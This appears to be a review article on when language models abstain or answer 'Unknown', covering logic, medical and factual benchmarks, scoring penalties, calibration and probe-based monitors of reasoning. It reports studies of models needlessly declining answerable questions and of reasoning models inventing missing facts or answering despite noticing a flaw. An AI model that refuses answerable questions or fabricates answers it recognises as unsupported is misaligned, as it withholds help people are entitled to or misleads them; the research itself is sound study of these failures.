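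Ling and colleagues argue that a model's reasoning often still supports the correct answer, but the model gives a different one at the last step. To test this, they used a small language classifier that judges whether one text supports or contradicts another to compare each piece of written reasoning with the conclusion in question. When the "Unknown" option was added, the share of items on which the classifier failed to find the correct label rose only slightly, from 34.4% to 37.0%, while answer accuracy fell by 19.8 points.

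The classifier misses the correct label on a third of items at baseline, so it will show little change however much the reasoning changes. On the items the models declined, it found the correct label in 40.6% of cases and the opposite label in 37.4%. When it found either label, that label was correct 52% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. It found no commitment in the other 22% of cases, and that figure is probably too low, because the method split long reasoning into passages and kept the strongest verdict from any passage. Ling and colleagues accept that this evidence cannot establish their claim without the reruns.

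Two worked examples from GPT-5.4-nano are evidence against a late override. In the first, every employee is a wage earner, every wage earner is human, Jack is either an employee or a wage earner, and Jack is either a human or a phone. The question is whether Jack is a thing and an iPhone. The correct answer is "False", because Jack must be human and so cannot be a phone. When "Uncertain" was an option, the model chose it and wrote that nothing in the premises forces Jack to be an iPhone.

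"Uncertain" is the right label for the model's argument. The model showed that the claim does not follow, but it never took the step from "human" to "not a phone", which would have shown that the claim is false. The experimenters nonetheless count this as reasoning that reached "False" and then gave a different final answer. Without the "Uncertain" option, the same unfinished argument would be enough to produce a correct "False".

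In the second example, without the "Unknown" option, the model linked five facts into a proof that Kendra is presidential. With the option, it noticed that no fact directly states that the greenbottle is a thirstiness, did not try to derive it, and answered "Unknown". The model could clearly have found the proof, but it stopped looking partway through its reasoning, and the final step only reported the result.

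The last piece of evidence comes from inside another model, Olmo-3-7B, whose developers released versions from different stages of training. The experimenters tracked the odds of "UNKNOWN" against the two definite answers using the logit lens, which converts each layer's activations into probabilities over words as though the network ended there. Adding the "Unknown" option raised those odds sharply only in the last eight of 33 layers. The average rise in the log odds was 13.9 (about a millionfold increase in the odds) in the version trained on examples of instructions and good responses, 4.7 in the base model, and 0.6 in a version trained by reinforcement learning alone.

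Only the prompt with the added option mentioned UNKNOWN, and it told the model when to choose that answer. Any model that follows instructions will make a newly permitted word more likely, whether or not it has worked out the answer. To show an override, the experimenters would have to find "true" or "false" in the middle layers and then see UNKNOWN replace it, and they acknowledge that they did not look for it there. They also required a one-word reply in this test, so there was no written reasoning to override.

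### Training, model size and difficulty

The Olmo comparison suggests that instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, makes it more likely to choose "Unknown". Ling and colleagues tested this on Google's Gemma models in four sizes, each in a base and a tuned version. In the two smaller sizes, tuning raised both accuracy and unnecessary abstention, and on FLD each extra point of accuracy came with 0.8 to 1.5 extra points of abstention. In the two larger sizes, the gap in abstention between the base and tuned versions mostly disappeared, because abstention fell with size in the tuned models and rose with size in the base models.

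They suggest that the training data does not distinguish examples where the model abstains because the question has no answer from examples where it abstains because the question is hard. The model answers "Unknown" in both cases and receives the same approval, so it may learn that "Unknown" is acceptable whenever the reasoning gets difficult. This would explain the pattern, but nobody has tested it by changing the training data.

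Models chose "Unknown" more often on FLD items that needed longer proofs, though the rate could exceed 20% even on items that needed three steps or fewer. Their choices were also stable. When asked three more times about the items they had declined, they declined 66.1% of them every time, compared with the 8.2% expected from independent draws at each model's own abstention rate for the dataset. This rules out random noise but not ignorance, since a model that cannot find a proof on one attempt will probably not find it on the next.

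### An exit on medical questions

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) view the extra option more favorably in *Knowing When to Abstain*. Their benchmark, MedAbstain, uses about 1,000 questions from each of two medical exam datasets. Each question comes in four versions, with its most important clue kept or removed and with or without an option to abstain. They report that offering the option "consistently increases model uncertainty and safer abstention" and has a much larger effect than removing the clue.

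Part of the rise in uncertainty comes from how they measured it. Their method, conformal prediction, selects a set of options for each question that is meant to include the correct one at least 90% of the time, and a larger set means more uncertainty. Adding an option can by itself enlarge the set. When GPT-4.1-nano reasoned step by step about the MedQA questions, its average set grew from exactly 5 options to 6. The set included every available option both times, so the model's measured uncertainty was already at the maximum before the extra option was added.

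The abstentions are a better guide, and they varied widely. The four GPT models in the study never abstained, even when the crucial clue was missing. One of them, GPT-4o, had declined more than half of its questions under the cautious prompt described earlier. Both the questions and the instructions were different here. Machcha and colleagues told the models that exactly one option was correct and that they should make their best effort to select it, which left little room to abstain.

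At the other end, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 60% of the intact MedQA questions when it reasoned step by step, and its accuracy fell from 53% to 27%. But it chose fairly well which questions to answer, and got 68% of them right. Per 100 questions, it lost about 26 correct answers and avoided about 34 errors, so abstaining improved its net score at any error penalty above 0.74. The option to abstain made this weak model's behavior safer in settings where errors have serious consequences.

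But Qwen2.5-7B was poor at detecting missing information. It abstained on 71% of questions when the essential clue was missing, only 11 points more than when the clue was there. Human annotators also reviewed 49 altered questions given to Qwen models and judged that abstaining was appropriate on 38. The models abstained on seven, five of them appropriately. Machcha and colleagues report this as 71% precision and 13% recall, and conclude that unnecessary abstention is rare. But choosing seven of the 49 questions at random would have given an expected precision of 78%. Seven abstentions are too few to show much, and they give no evidence that the models abstained more accurately than chance.

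Qwen's 60% also limits the claim that extra options don't affect answers to multiple-choice questions, as do results from newer models. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT models 194 questions about findings in Arctic research, with "I abstain from answering" as a fifth option. When the correct answer was among the choices, abstention rates ranged from 0.0% (ChatGPT 5.6 Terra) to 63.0% (ChatGPT Astra), with the three Claude models between 36% and 49%. Many of these abstentions may have been sensible, because the findings are obscure, and the study didn't include a round without the abstain option that could have shown whether they were. Still, the results show that models can abstain often on multiple-choice questions when given the option.

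### When an exit helps

An "Unknown" option is useful when it is the correct answer to some questions. Ling and colleagues also gave the models 300 items with the correct label "Unknown" from each logic dataset. The models chose "Unknown" on 85.1% of these, compared with 34.5% of the items that had a definite answer, so they distinguished the two groups imperfectly. If the two kinds of item were equally common, an "Unknown" from these models would be right about 71% of the time.

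The main experiment had no undetermined items, so the "Unknown" option could only lower accuracy there. Suppose a share u of the items is truly undetermined. Without the option, every answer to those items is wrong, so adding it raises overall accuracy by 0.851u. It also lowers overall accuracy by 0.198(1 − u) through its effect on the other items. The net effect is positive when u is above about 19%. Penalizing errors lowers that threshold, and with a penalty above 1.35 the option improves the score even if every item has an answer.

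A benchmark will therefore make the option look harmful if all its questions are answerable, and make every abstention look correct if none are. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, focused on questions that models should decline, and found that training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average. Ling and colleagues see no conflict with their own result. They attribute both failures to training that does not separate what a model can answer from what it cannot.

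The wording of the exit can also matter when the prompt doesn't define what it means. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on medical questions. In some difficult clinical cases, it replaced the correct option with an exit. GPT-5.2 chose that exit more than half the time when it read "None of the Above", but only 25% of the time when it read "I don't know" and 20% when it read "I need assistance". Choosing "None of the Above" makes a claim about the options, while choosing either of the others admits a limitation of the model. The logic models showed the same preference when they explained their abstentions, because they almost always gave a problem with the question as the reason.

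## Stating a penalty for wrong answers

Most of the prompts described so far did not state the penalty for a wrong answer, so they left the appropriate level of caution unspecified. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Nature* that ordinary benchmarks have a worse fault, because they do not penalize wrong answers. They propose stating a penalty in each question. In later experiments, models responded weakly to stated penalties, and sometimes not at all.

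### Why guessing pays

The argument covers two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Some facts follow no pattern, such as the birthday of a private person, so a model can learn them only by meeting them in its training data. Kalai and colleagues relate the model's errors to a simpler task, which is to decide whether a given text is valid. Half the test cases for this task are valid texts and half are random errors. The model's verdict is "valid" if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

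error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid texts and δ measures a form of miscalibration. Every birthday has 364 wrong dates for one right one, so |V|/|E| is small, and pretraining tends to keep δ small too. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore produce false ones. In a simplified setting, the error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear only once. If that share is 20% for birthdays, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

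These errors come from ignorance, and a finished model does not have to state them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that a program would never hallucinate if it looked up answers in a database and returned "I don't know" when it found none.

The second part of the argument is about why later training doesn't remove the guesses. Most benchmarks award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a mistake or an abstention. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than an abstention. Developers use these scores to choose training methods and compare models, which favors models that guess.

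Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed use this kind of grading. The exception, WildBench, rates replies to real user chats from 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" might earn a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a "fair" reply containing factual errors earns a 5 or 6.

Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the other 63.2%. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, but with a penalty of 1 point per error, it would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini would score −5.

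Kalai and colleagues also ran GPT-5-mini with an instruction to guess, which amounts to a forced-answer test. Its abstentions fell to 1.5% and its accuracy rose to 21.8%. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, so nearly all its abstentions reflected ignorance. (GPT-4o was right on about 60% of the questions it declined, but it had four options to choose from.)

Guessing raises a model's expected score when wrong answers carry no penalty, but the claim that this scoring leads models to guess is an inference. Kalai and colleagues did not measure how much of any model's guessing results from its developer's pursuit of accuracy. GPT-5-mini is a cautious model that its developer released despite the incentive to maximize accuracy.

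### Putting the penalty in the question

Penalizing wrong answers is an old practice, used in India's engineering entrance exams and formerly in the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, a format they call an open rubric. They also propose that popular benchmarks adopt this format, because few leaderboards include separate hallucination tests. One sample wording gives 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, "hence abstain if <50% likely to be correct".

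Stating the penalty makes the comparison between models fairer, because a single model can then adapt to any penalty by abstaining more when it is higher. When the penalty is hidden, a model that answers more often scores better if the penalty is low, and one that abstains more often scores better if it is high, so no model is best at every penalty unless it is always right.

To test the idea, they gave four leading models of early 2026 all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without a stated rule. They also tried a consistency check in which the model answered each question twice, then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did not, a program replaced the reply with "I don't know".

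| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Same, with check | Score at λ = 1, no rule stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check raised every score when the prompt stated the rule. Without the rule, it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer judged on accuracy would have a reason to leave the check out.

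In the table, stating the rule raised all four scores at a penalty of 1, by 0.03 to 0.20 points per question, so the models changed their behavior and gained from it. The further gain from the check shows that they still missed usable evidence of wrong answers. Two different answers to the same question are evidence that at least one is wrong, and a model could have found that evidence without help.

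Kalai and colleagues report that the models abstained more at each higher threshold in all cases but one, but still did not abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by always abstaining.

When the penalty was zero, the prompt told the models to guess, and Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose to 0.46, from 0.37 with no rule stated. Its scores imply that it had abstained on about 33% of the questions before, and that it could answer roughly a quarter of those. So it was too cautious on some questions when no rule was stated, though it was too bold overall when the penalty was high.

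People rarely state a penalty when they ask a question, so a model that behaves well under a stated penalty may not do so in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limit of open rubrics.

### Ten models and penalties up to 100

Wang and colleagues tested the response to penalties over a much wider range, from 0.1 to 100, in a framework they call RiskEval. They gave ten models questions from three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), with expert-level questions in many fields; GPQA Diamond, with graduate-level science questions; and GSM8K, with grade-school math problems. In the prompt, they told the models the points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, and asked for a confidence level. They did not state the threshold, so the models had to work it out.

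Two measures compare a model's actions with its own stated confidence, c. Policy consistency is the share of questions on which the model follows the threshold rule, with c in place of its true chance of being right. Regret is the expected score the model gives up by breaking the rule, on the assumption that c is accurate:

regret = (1 + λ) × |c − τ| if the action breaks the rule, and 0 if it doesn't.

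At a penalty of λ = 10, for example, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.909. A model that answers with 80% confidence has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 points. Abstaining would earn 0, so the regret from answering is 1.2. Dividing this by 1 + λ gives a normalized regret of 0.109, which is the distance between the model's confidence and the threshold. Dividing the actual score by 1 + λ gives what Wang and colleagues call normalized utility.

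Abstention rates and stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose. At penalties of 10 and above on HLE, policy consistency ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode to 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Consistency was much higher at low penalties, but only because, under the rule, a confident model should then answer almost everything, and the models did so regardless of the penalty.

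The prompt may have encouraged this by asking for "your best answer", which fits poorly with an option to abstain. But a second version that told the models to abstain if they weren't confident enough made almost no difference.

Both measures favor overconfidence. A model that states 100% confidence in every answer and never abstains has perfect consistency and no regret, however often it is wrong. On HLE, Qwen3-Next had the lowest normalized regret of the ten models (0.025) because its average stated confidence was 94%, yet its normalized utility was −0.790. GPT-5-nano's stated confidence was the most accurate by one standard measure, the Brier score, but the model had the highest regret (0.368). Its average confidence was only 51% and it answered anyway, which broke the rule by a wide margin.

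### Applying the threshold outside the model

Wang and colleagues then decided for the models whether to abstain, by comparing each stated confidence with the threshold and scoring the reply as an abstention when the confidence was too low. At penalties of 10 and above on HLE, this improved every model's score. GPT-5-nano gained the most, with its normalized utility rising from −0.688 to −0.004. They conclude that the models often have a useful confidence signal but fail to act on it.

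Always abstaining would score 0 and requires no knowledge, yet all ten models still scored below 0 after the repair. GPT-5-nano probably came so close to 0 because its confidence rarely reached a threshold of 91% or more, so the repaired policy abstained on nearly every question. Its large gain is therefore weak evidence that its confidence could separate right answers from wrong ones.

Stated confidence on HLE was also badly calibrated. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was between 47 and 85 percentage points. GPT-4.1-mini stated an average confidence of 91%, with a gap of 84 points, which implies that it was right about 7% of the time. A model with such a false picture of its own ability would answer too much even if it followed the rule perfectly. Much of the failure on HLE is therefore ignorance, both of the answers and of how often the model is wrong. (The HLE results also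 rest on only 128 questions per penalty.)

GPQA Diamond is a better test of the claim, because four of the ten models had calibration gaps below 10 points there. For GPT-5-mini, one of the four, actions matched stated confidence only 16% of the time at penalties of 10 and above, and normalized utility was −0.181. The outside threshold raised its utility to 0.007, slightly better than always abstaining. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek's thinking mode also ended above zero. These gains over abstaining look tiny partly because even a perfect score at a penalty of 10 is only 1/11, or 0.09, but they are still small margins on 198 questions. There is stronger evidence for the larger result, that GPT-5-mini stated roughly accurate doubts about its answers and then submitted nearly all of them at penalties high enough that it should have abstained more often.

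The outside threshold can also make results worse. On GSM8K, GPT-5-nano solved nearly every problem but stated an average confidence of only 81%. Averaged over all penalties, the threshold lowered its normalized utility from 0.434 to 0.425 because it replaced correct answers with abstentions.

### Paying for abstention

If a penalty for errors does little, a reward for abstaining might do more. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested a prompt that combines three elements. It asks for a confidence level, announces payoffs, and lists five principles of honest communication, such as making no assumptions without evidence. In the main test, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0.4. Answering pays under these terms when

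p − (1 − p) > 0.4,

that is, when p is above 0.7.

The questions came from PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. After each abstention, the experimenters asked the model for its best guess, to count the correct answers it had withheld. They compared the prompt with a simpler method, which ranks a model's answers by stated confidence and keeps the top ones, as many as the model gave under the prompt.

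| Model | Wrong among answers, plain prompt | Share answered, full prompt | Wrong among answers, full prompt | Wrong among answers, confidence ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 53.3% | 56% | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.4% | 71% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.3% | 45% | 51.5% | 57.1% |

The full prompt clearly reduced errors among the answers the models gave. Its advantage over the ranking method is less clear. Zong and colleagues measure the quality of abstention as the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld, and they report an average improvement of 28.7%. The measure fell by 8% for GPT-5 mini but rose by 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama, so the average depends heavily on Llama, the oldest and weakest model.

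With the full prompt, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones. About one in five of its abstentions was on a question it then answered correctly. Lucky guesses are rare on open questions like these, so most of those correct answers probably reflect knowledge.

Under the payoffs in its prompt, a model had to be right on more than 70% of the questions it answered to score better than by always abstaining. None of the three models reached that threshold. GPT-5 mini was right on 64.5%, Gemini on 67.8% and Llama on 48.5%. GPT-5 mini scored about 0.34 points per question, but would have scored 0.4 by abstaining on all of them. When a plainer prompt only told it to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered 29% of the questions and got 78% of those right, which would have scored about 0.45 under the same payoffs. Answering so few questions suits these payoffs better,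 although Zong and colleagues count low coverage as a drawback.

They also tried extreme payoffs with GPT-5 mini. In the table below, the thresholds follow from the payoffs, and the share of questions answered follows from the error rates they report. (The first row has more errors than the main test because its figures match the prompt without the five principles.)

| Payoff for correct / wrong / abstaining | Answer only above | Share answered | Wrong among answers |
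|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −1 / 0.4 | 70% | about 69% | 41.8% |
| 100 / −1 / 0.4 | 1.4% | about 75% | 44.5% |
| 1 / −100 / 0.4 | 99.4% | about 69% | 42.5% |
| 1 / −1 / 40 | never | about 43% | 28.5% |

Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 had almost no effect on GPT-5 mini. It still answered about two-thirds of the questions and got more than 40% of those wrong, even though only near certainty would have justified an answer. Rewarding abstention made the model answer less often, but the effect was far smaller than it should have been. When an abstention earned 40 times as much as a correct answer, the model should have stopped answering altogether, but it still answered about 43% of the questions.

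Other parts of the prompt also affected how often GPT-5 mini abstained. Without the five principles, it answered 68% of the questions instead of 56%. Without the request for a confidence level, it answered only 25%. Wang and colleagues' prompts also asked for a confidence level, which may be one reason their models abstained so little.

### A threshold that stays put

Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence influences whether a model abstains, while Wang and colleagues found that the penalty barely does. These results are compatible because a model can compare its confidence with the same threshold whatever the penalty.

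On the ten questions from the first section, a model's chances of being right run from 0.9 to 0.1. Suppose the model answers whenever its confidence is above 55%, whatever penalty the prompt states. It answers five questions, and on average it gets 3.9 right and 1.1 wrong, so its expected score is 3.9 − 1.1λ.

| Penalty (λ) | Correct threshold | Score with threshold fixed at 55% | Best possible score |
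|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | 0 |

At any fixed penalty, an experimenter comparing questions would find that this model's confidence fully determines whether it abstains. But raising the penalty on the same questions would not change any of its decisions.

If the fixed threshold is low enough, even the first effect can't be observed. A model that abstains only when its confidence is below 40%, but never states a confidence below 50%, will answer every question, so an experimenter couldn't tell from its answers whether it uses its confidence. This may explain the low abstention rates on HLE.

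In Zong and colleagues' main test, GPT-5 mini stated 80% to 100% confidence in most of its correct answers. The guesses it gave after abstaining were mostly wrong, and its stated confidence in them clustered near 30%. Yet multiplying the penalty by 100 on the same questions barely changed its behavior. The model rated its confidence in the guesses only after abstaining, so the abstention itself may have lowered that confidence.

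A plain instruction, however, moved the threshold much further than raising the penalty in a scoring rule did. GPT-5 mini abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions when it had no instructions about guessing, and on 1.5% when instructed to guess.

One plausible reason is that the model must take the extra step of converting a penalty into a threshold to compare with its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues' prompt stated the threshold as a percentage, and GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose. Kalai and colleagues' sample wordings also state the threshold, and their models responded too. Wang and colleagues stated only the penalty. Their models could surely divide 10 by 11 if asked, so the difficulty would lie in doing the calculation unprompted and then acting on the result. But the three experiments also used different models and questions, so testing this explanation directly would require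 giving the same models the same questions under both wordings.

### How the newest models score

Most of the models in these experiments are now at least a generation old. The firm Artificial Analysis runs a public test of factual recall on current models, without search tools or supplied documents. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience*. When it began, Artificial Analysis (2025) explained that grading without a penalty encourages models to attempt every question, much the same reason that Kalai's group gave. All but three of the models tested then were more likely to hallucinate than to give a correct answer.

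The main result is a net score, in which a correct answer counts +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, on a scale from −100 to 100. This amounts to a penalty of 1, so answering pays above 50% confidence. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version of the test, also gives a "hallucination rate", defined as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

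The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. It differs from selective risk because its denominator excludes correct answers.

In two announcements, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm reported these rates:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate | Reported |
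|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% | October 2026 |

A model can have a high hallucination rate even when most of its answers are right. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the test in December 2026, answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67. The difference implies that it gets about 12% wrong and gives partial answers or abstains on about 9%. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57%, because it answers wrongly on 12 of the 21 percentage points it doesn't get right, but about 87% of its definite answers are correct. Some of its errors may also be bad luck on questions worth answering.

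A model can have a low hallucination rate without much knowledge. The third-lowest rate on the current page, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. A cautious model that got 40% of the questions right, got 2.4% wrong and declined the rest would have a hallucination rate of 4%, but a net score of only about 38. It would outscore Claude Fable 5.2 only if the penalty for an error were above about 4.

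A model can also lower its hallucination rate by declining questions it could have answered correctly, because those questions are added to the denominator. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% means that when it didn't give a right answer, it seldom gave a wrong one. The test has no forced-answer round, so it doesn't show how many correct answers the model withheld.

The effort setting also affects the result. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% on medium effort, compared with the 11% it reported in October for high effort. Leaked questions seem to have little effect on scores. The firm publishes some questions and keeps others private, and across 86 models the average difference in net score between the two sets was 0.2 points.

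The gap between 4% and 59% is relevant to Kalai and colleagues' argument about incentives. The companies behind these models compete on much the same accuracy-based leaderboards, yet their models differ widely in how often they guess. Accuracy grading may push every developer toward guessing, but developers still have a great deal of control over how often their models do it.

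## Reasoning models that notice a flawed question and still answer it

A model should abstain when a math problem omits a number needed to answer it. Reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, often answer such problems anyway. Sometimes they do this even after identifying what is missing in their reasoning.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The problems came from SUM, a dataset of competition math problems altered to make them unanswerable, for example by deleting a key fact, adding an unrealistic condition or removing the question. The prompt instructed the models to use only the information provided, make no further assumptions, and reply "I don't know" with a reason if a problem lacked information or had no solution.

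Even with these instructions, the models abstained on only 16.9% to 54.2% of the 284 flawed problems in the test set. In one of the two types of failure, a model invented the missing condition and solved the problem. For example, one problem asked how much a buyer would save by ordering an appliance through a television advertisement but gave no delivery charge. The model added a charge of $9.99 and answered 6. That figure is oddly specific, and SUM alters published competition problems, so the model may have partly recalled the original. If so, it may not have detected that anything was missing.

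In the other failure, which Liu and colleagues call cognitive fixation, the model never finished. One problem asked for [(1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3] − [1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3)] without defining the operation ⊗. The model wrote that the problem might lack information, then considered whether the operation was associative, and kept going over the same points until it reached the 10,000-token limit.

| Model | Abstained | Invented an answer | Ran out of tokens | Abstained after repair | Accuracy on answerable problems, before and after repair |
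|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% | 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% | 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 25.0% | 38.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 16.6% | 36.3% | 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 17.9% | 27.8% | 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

On SUM, every model ran out of tokens more often than it invented an answer. On UMWP, a set of easier word problems, models ran out of tokens on at most 16% of flawed problems, and their main failure was inventing answers.

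### Interrupting the reasoning

To find out whether the models had noticed the flaws, Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed responses partway through. They stopped the circling responses at the word "wait" and the ones with invented answers at paragraph breaks. At each stop, they made the model fill in a final answer and also asked it to explain why the question was unanswerable. The model could answer "I don't know" at a stopping point in more than half of the circling cases and in a notable share of the cases with invented answers. It often explained the flaw correctly in both.

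Liu and colleagues also trained probes on 2,000 pairs of sound and flawed problems. Each probe used the activations at each token to predict whether the problem was answerable, and they averaged its predictions up to that point in the reasoning. Accuracy rose as the reasoning went on, and for most models it passed 80% by the end. They conclude that the models "err knowingly", meaning that they recognize the flaws but fail to act on them.

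The interruptions are weaker evidence for this than they seem. A long response has many stopping points, and an "I don't know" at any of them appears to count. Suppose a model gave that reply at random 5% of the time. Over 20 independent stops, the chance of getting it at least once would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

Replies taken from a single chain of reasoning are not independent, so the true inflation is probably smaller. Measuring it would require interrupting the reasoning on answerable problems in the same way, but the reported results for this test cover only unanswerable ones.

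Liu and colleagues asked for explanations because a model can easily produce "I don't know" by chance. But asking why a question is unanswerable reveals that it is, so a model that had not noticed the flaw could then look for it and find it. The grader, another language model, also accepted partly complete explanations.

Another of their measurements suggests a milder conclusion. In the failed responses, the models output "I don't know" at fewer stopping points, and with less confidence, than in responses that ended in abstention. The models may have been somewhat uncertain in the failed cases, but less so than when they abstained.

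The probe results may reflect little more than the words the model has just written, because the probes read activations during the reasoning, which often mentions what a flawed question is missing. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, avoided this problem by reading activations before the model wrote anything. Their flawed questions, such as one asking for the value of cot(−540°), had no valid answer under the rules of math or code. A single direction in the activations separated these from answerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.939 across 11 models.

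Some of that separation probably comes from surface features. A direction built to separate harmful requests from harmless ones also distinguished the math questions, with an average AUROC of 0.834. Du and Hu use "the model knows" to mean only that the activations contain a readable signal, which the model may not use.

### A monitor that intervenes

Liu and colleagues then used their probe to correct these failures during reasoning. Their program divides the reasoning into segments, for example at each "wait", and after each one uses the probe to estimate the chance that the problem is unanswerable. If the estimate passes a threshold (0.6 on SUM), the program inserts a statement that the question may lack information, along with instructions to make no assumptions and to stop and output "I don't know" if the reasoning depends on anything missing. The program also ends the reasoning early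 so the model doesn't keep repeating itself.

The repair raised abstention on flawed problems to between 60.9% and 78.2%. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by 1 to 2.5 points in four models and rose by 0.7 points in the fifth. The test had 284 answerable problems, so the largest drop was about seven problems.

For every 100 abstentions the repair added, it added between 78 and 88 correct explanations of the flaw, so in most of the new abstentions the models were not just following the instruction. But the instruction also told them that something might be missing, so these results show that the models could find the flaw with a hint, not whether they had already found it.

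A variant without the instruction gives no such hint and only ends the reasoning early when the probe is triggered. With this variant, the share of responses that ran out of tokens fell by 15 to 33 percentage points. Depending on the model, between 47% and 69% of that reduction went to correct abstentions, and the rest went to invented answers. Models that were made to finish instead of running out of tokens therefore often invented an answer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had already concluded that the problem was unanswerable.

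Another variant serves as a rough control for the interruptions. It prompts the model for an answer at each "wait" and inserts the instruction as soon as the model replies "I don't know". If the models often gave that reply on sound problems, their accuracy on those problems should have dropped sharply, but it fell by only 0.7 to 6.0 points on SUM. This doesn't measure how often such false alarms occurred, because a model could still answer after the instruction, and a false alarm on a problem it would have got wrong anyway would not have lowered its accuracy.

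### Monitoring sound problems too

In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms directly. They trained probes of the same design, checked their scores every 250 tokens, and stopped the model if any score passed a threshold. They set the threshold on sound grade-school problems so that false alarms would be rare, then tested it on four other collections of sound and flawed problems.

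For two models with 14 billion parameters, the probes worked well on the two collections of simpler problems, where they stopped the models on 3% to 6% of the sound problems and 56% to 88% of the flawed ones. On the two harder collections, they stopped the models on nearly all the flawed problems but also on 31% to 41% of the sound ones. Xie and colleagues suggest that the probes respond to a mixture of signals that varies with the kind of problem. The models also reasoned at much greater length on the harder collections, which gives a probe more chances to raise a false alarm, just as repeated interruptions give a model more chances to say "I don't know".

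Xie and colleagues' own method uses only the written reasoning. It counts occurrences of 102 phrases that signal missing information or impossibility, then divides the total by the number of tokens written so far. For each sound problem in a calibration set, they record the highest ratio reached at any check. They set the threshold so that only a small share of these maximums exceed it. Using the maximum accounts for the repeated checks.

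On average across 12 models, this method stopped the models on 49% to 75% of the flawed problems, depending on the collection, and on 3% to 6% of the sound ones. Without intervention, the same models abstained on at most 9% of the flawed problems. This is better evidence than the interruptions because it includes sound problems as a control and doesn't use a leading question. Models write about missing information much more often when information is missing, and then usually answer anyway. However, a model that mentions missing information has not necessarily concluded that the question has no answer.

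### How many failures are knowing ones

Two other studies looked for explicit statements in the reasoning that the question was flawed. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model read each response to a flawed question and judge whether the reasoning recognized that information was missing. They checked these judgments against those of human annotators. People also reviewed 200 abstentions and found that the abstaining model had identified the missing condition in every one. Subtracting the abstention rate from the detection rate therefore gives the share of questions on which a model noticed the flaw but did not abstain.

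| Model | Noticed and abstained | Noticed but did not abstain | Did not notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 18.6% | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 21.1% | 31.8% | 47.1% |

By this count, the reasoning identified the flaw in about 33% of the first model's failures and 40% of the second's.

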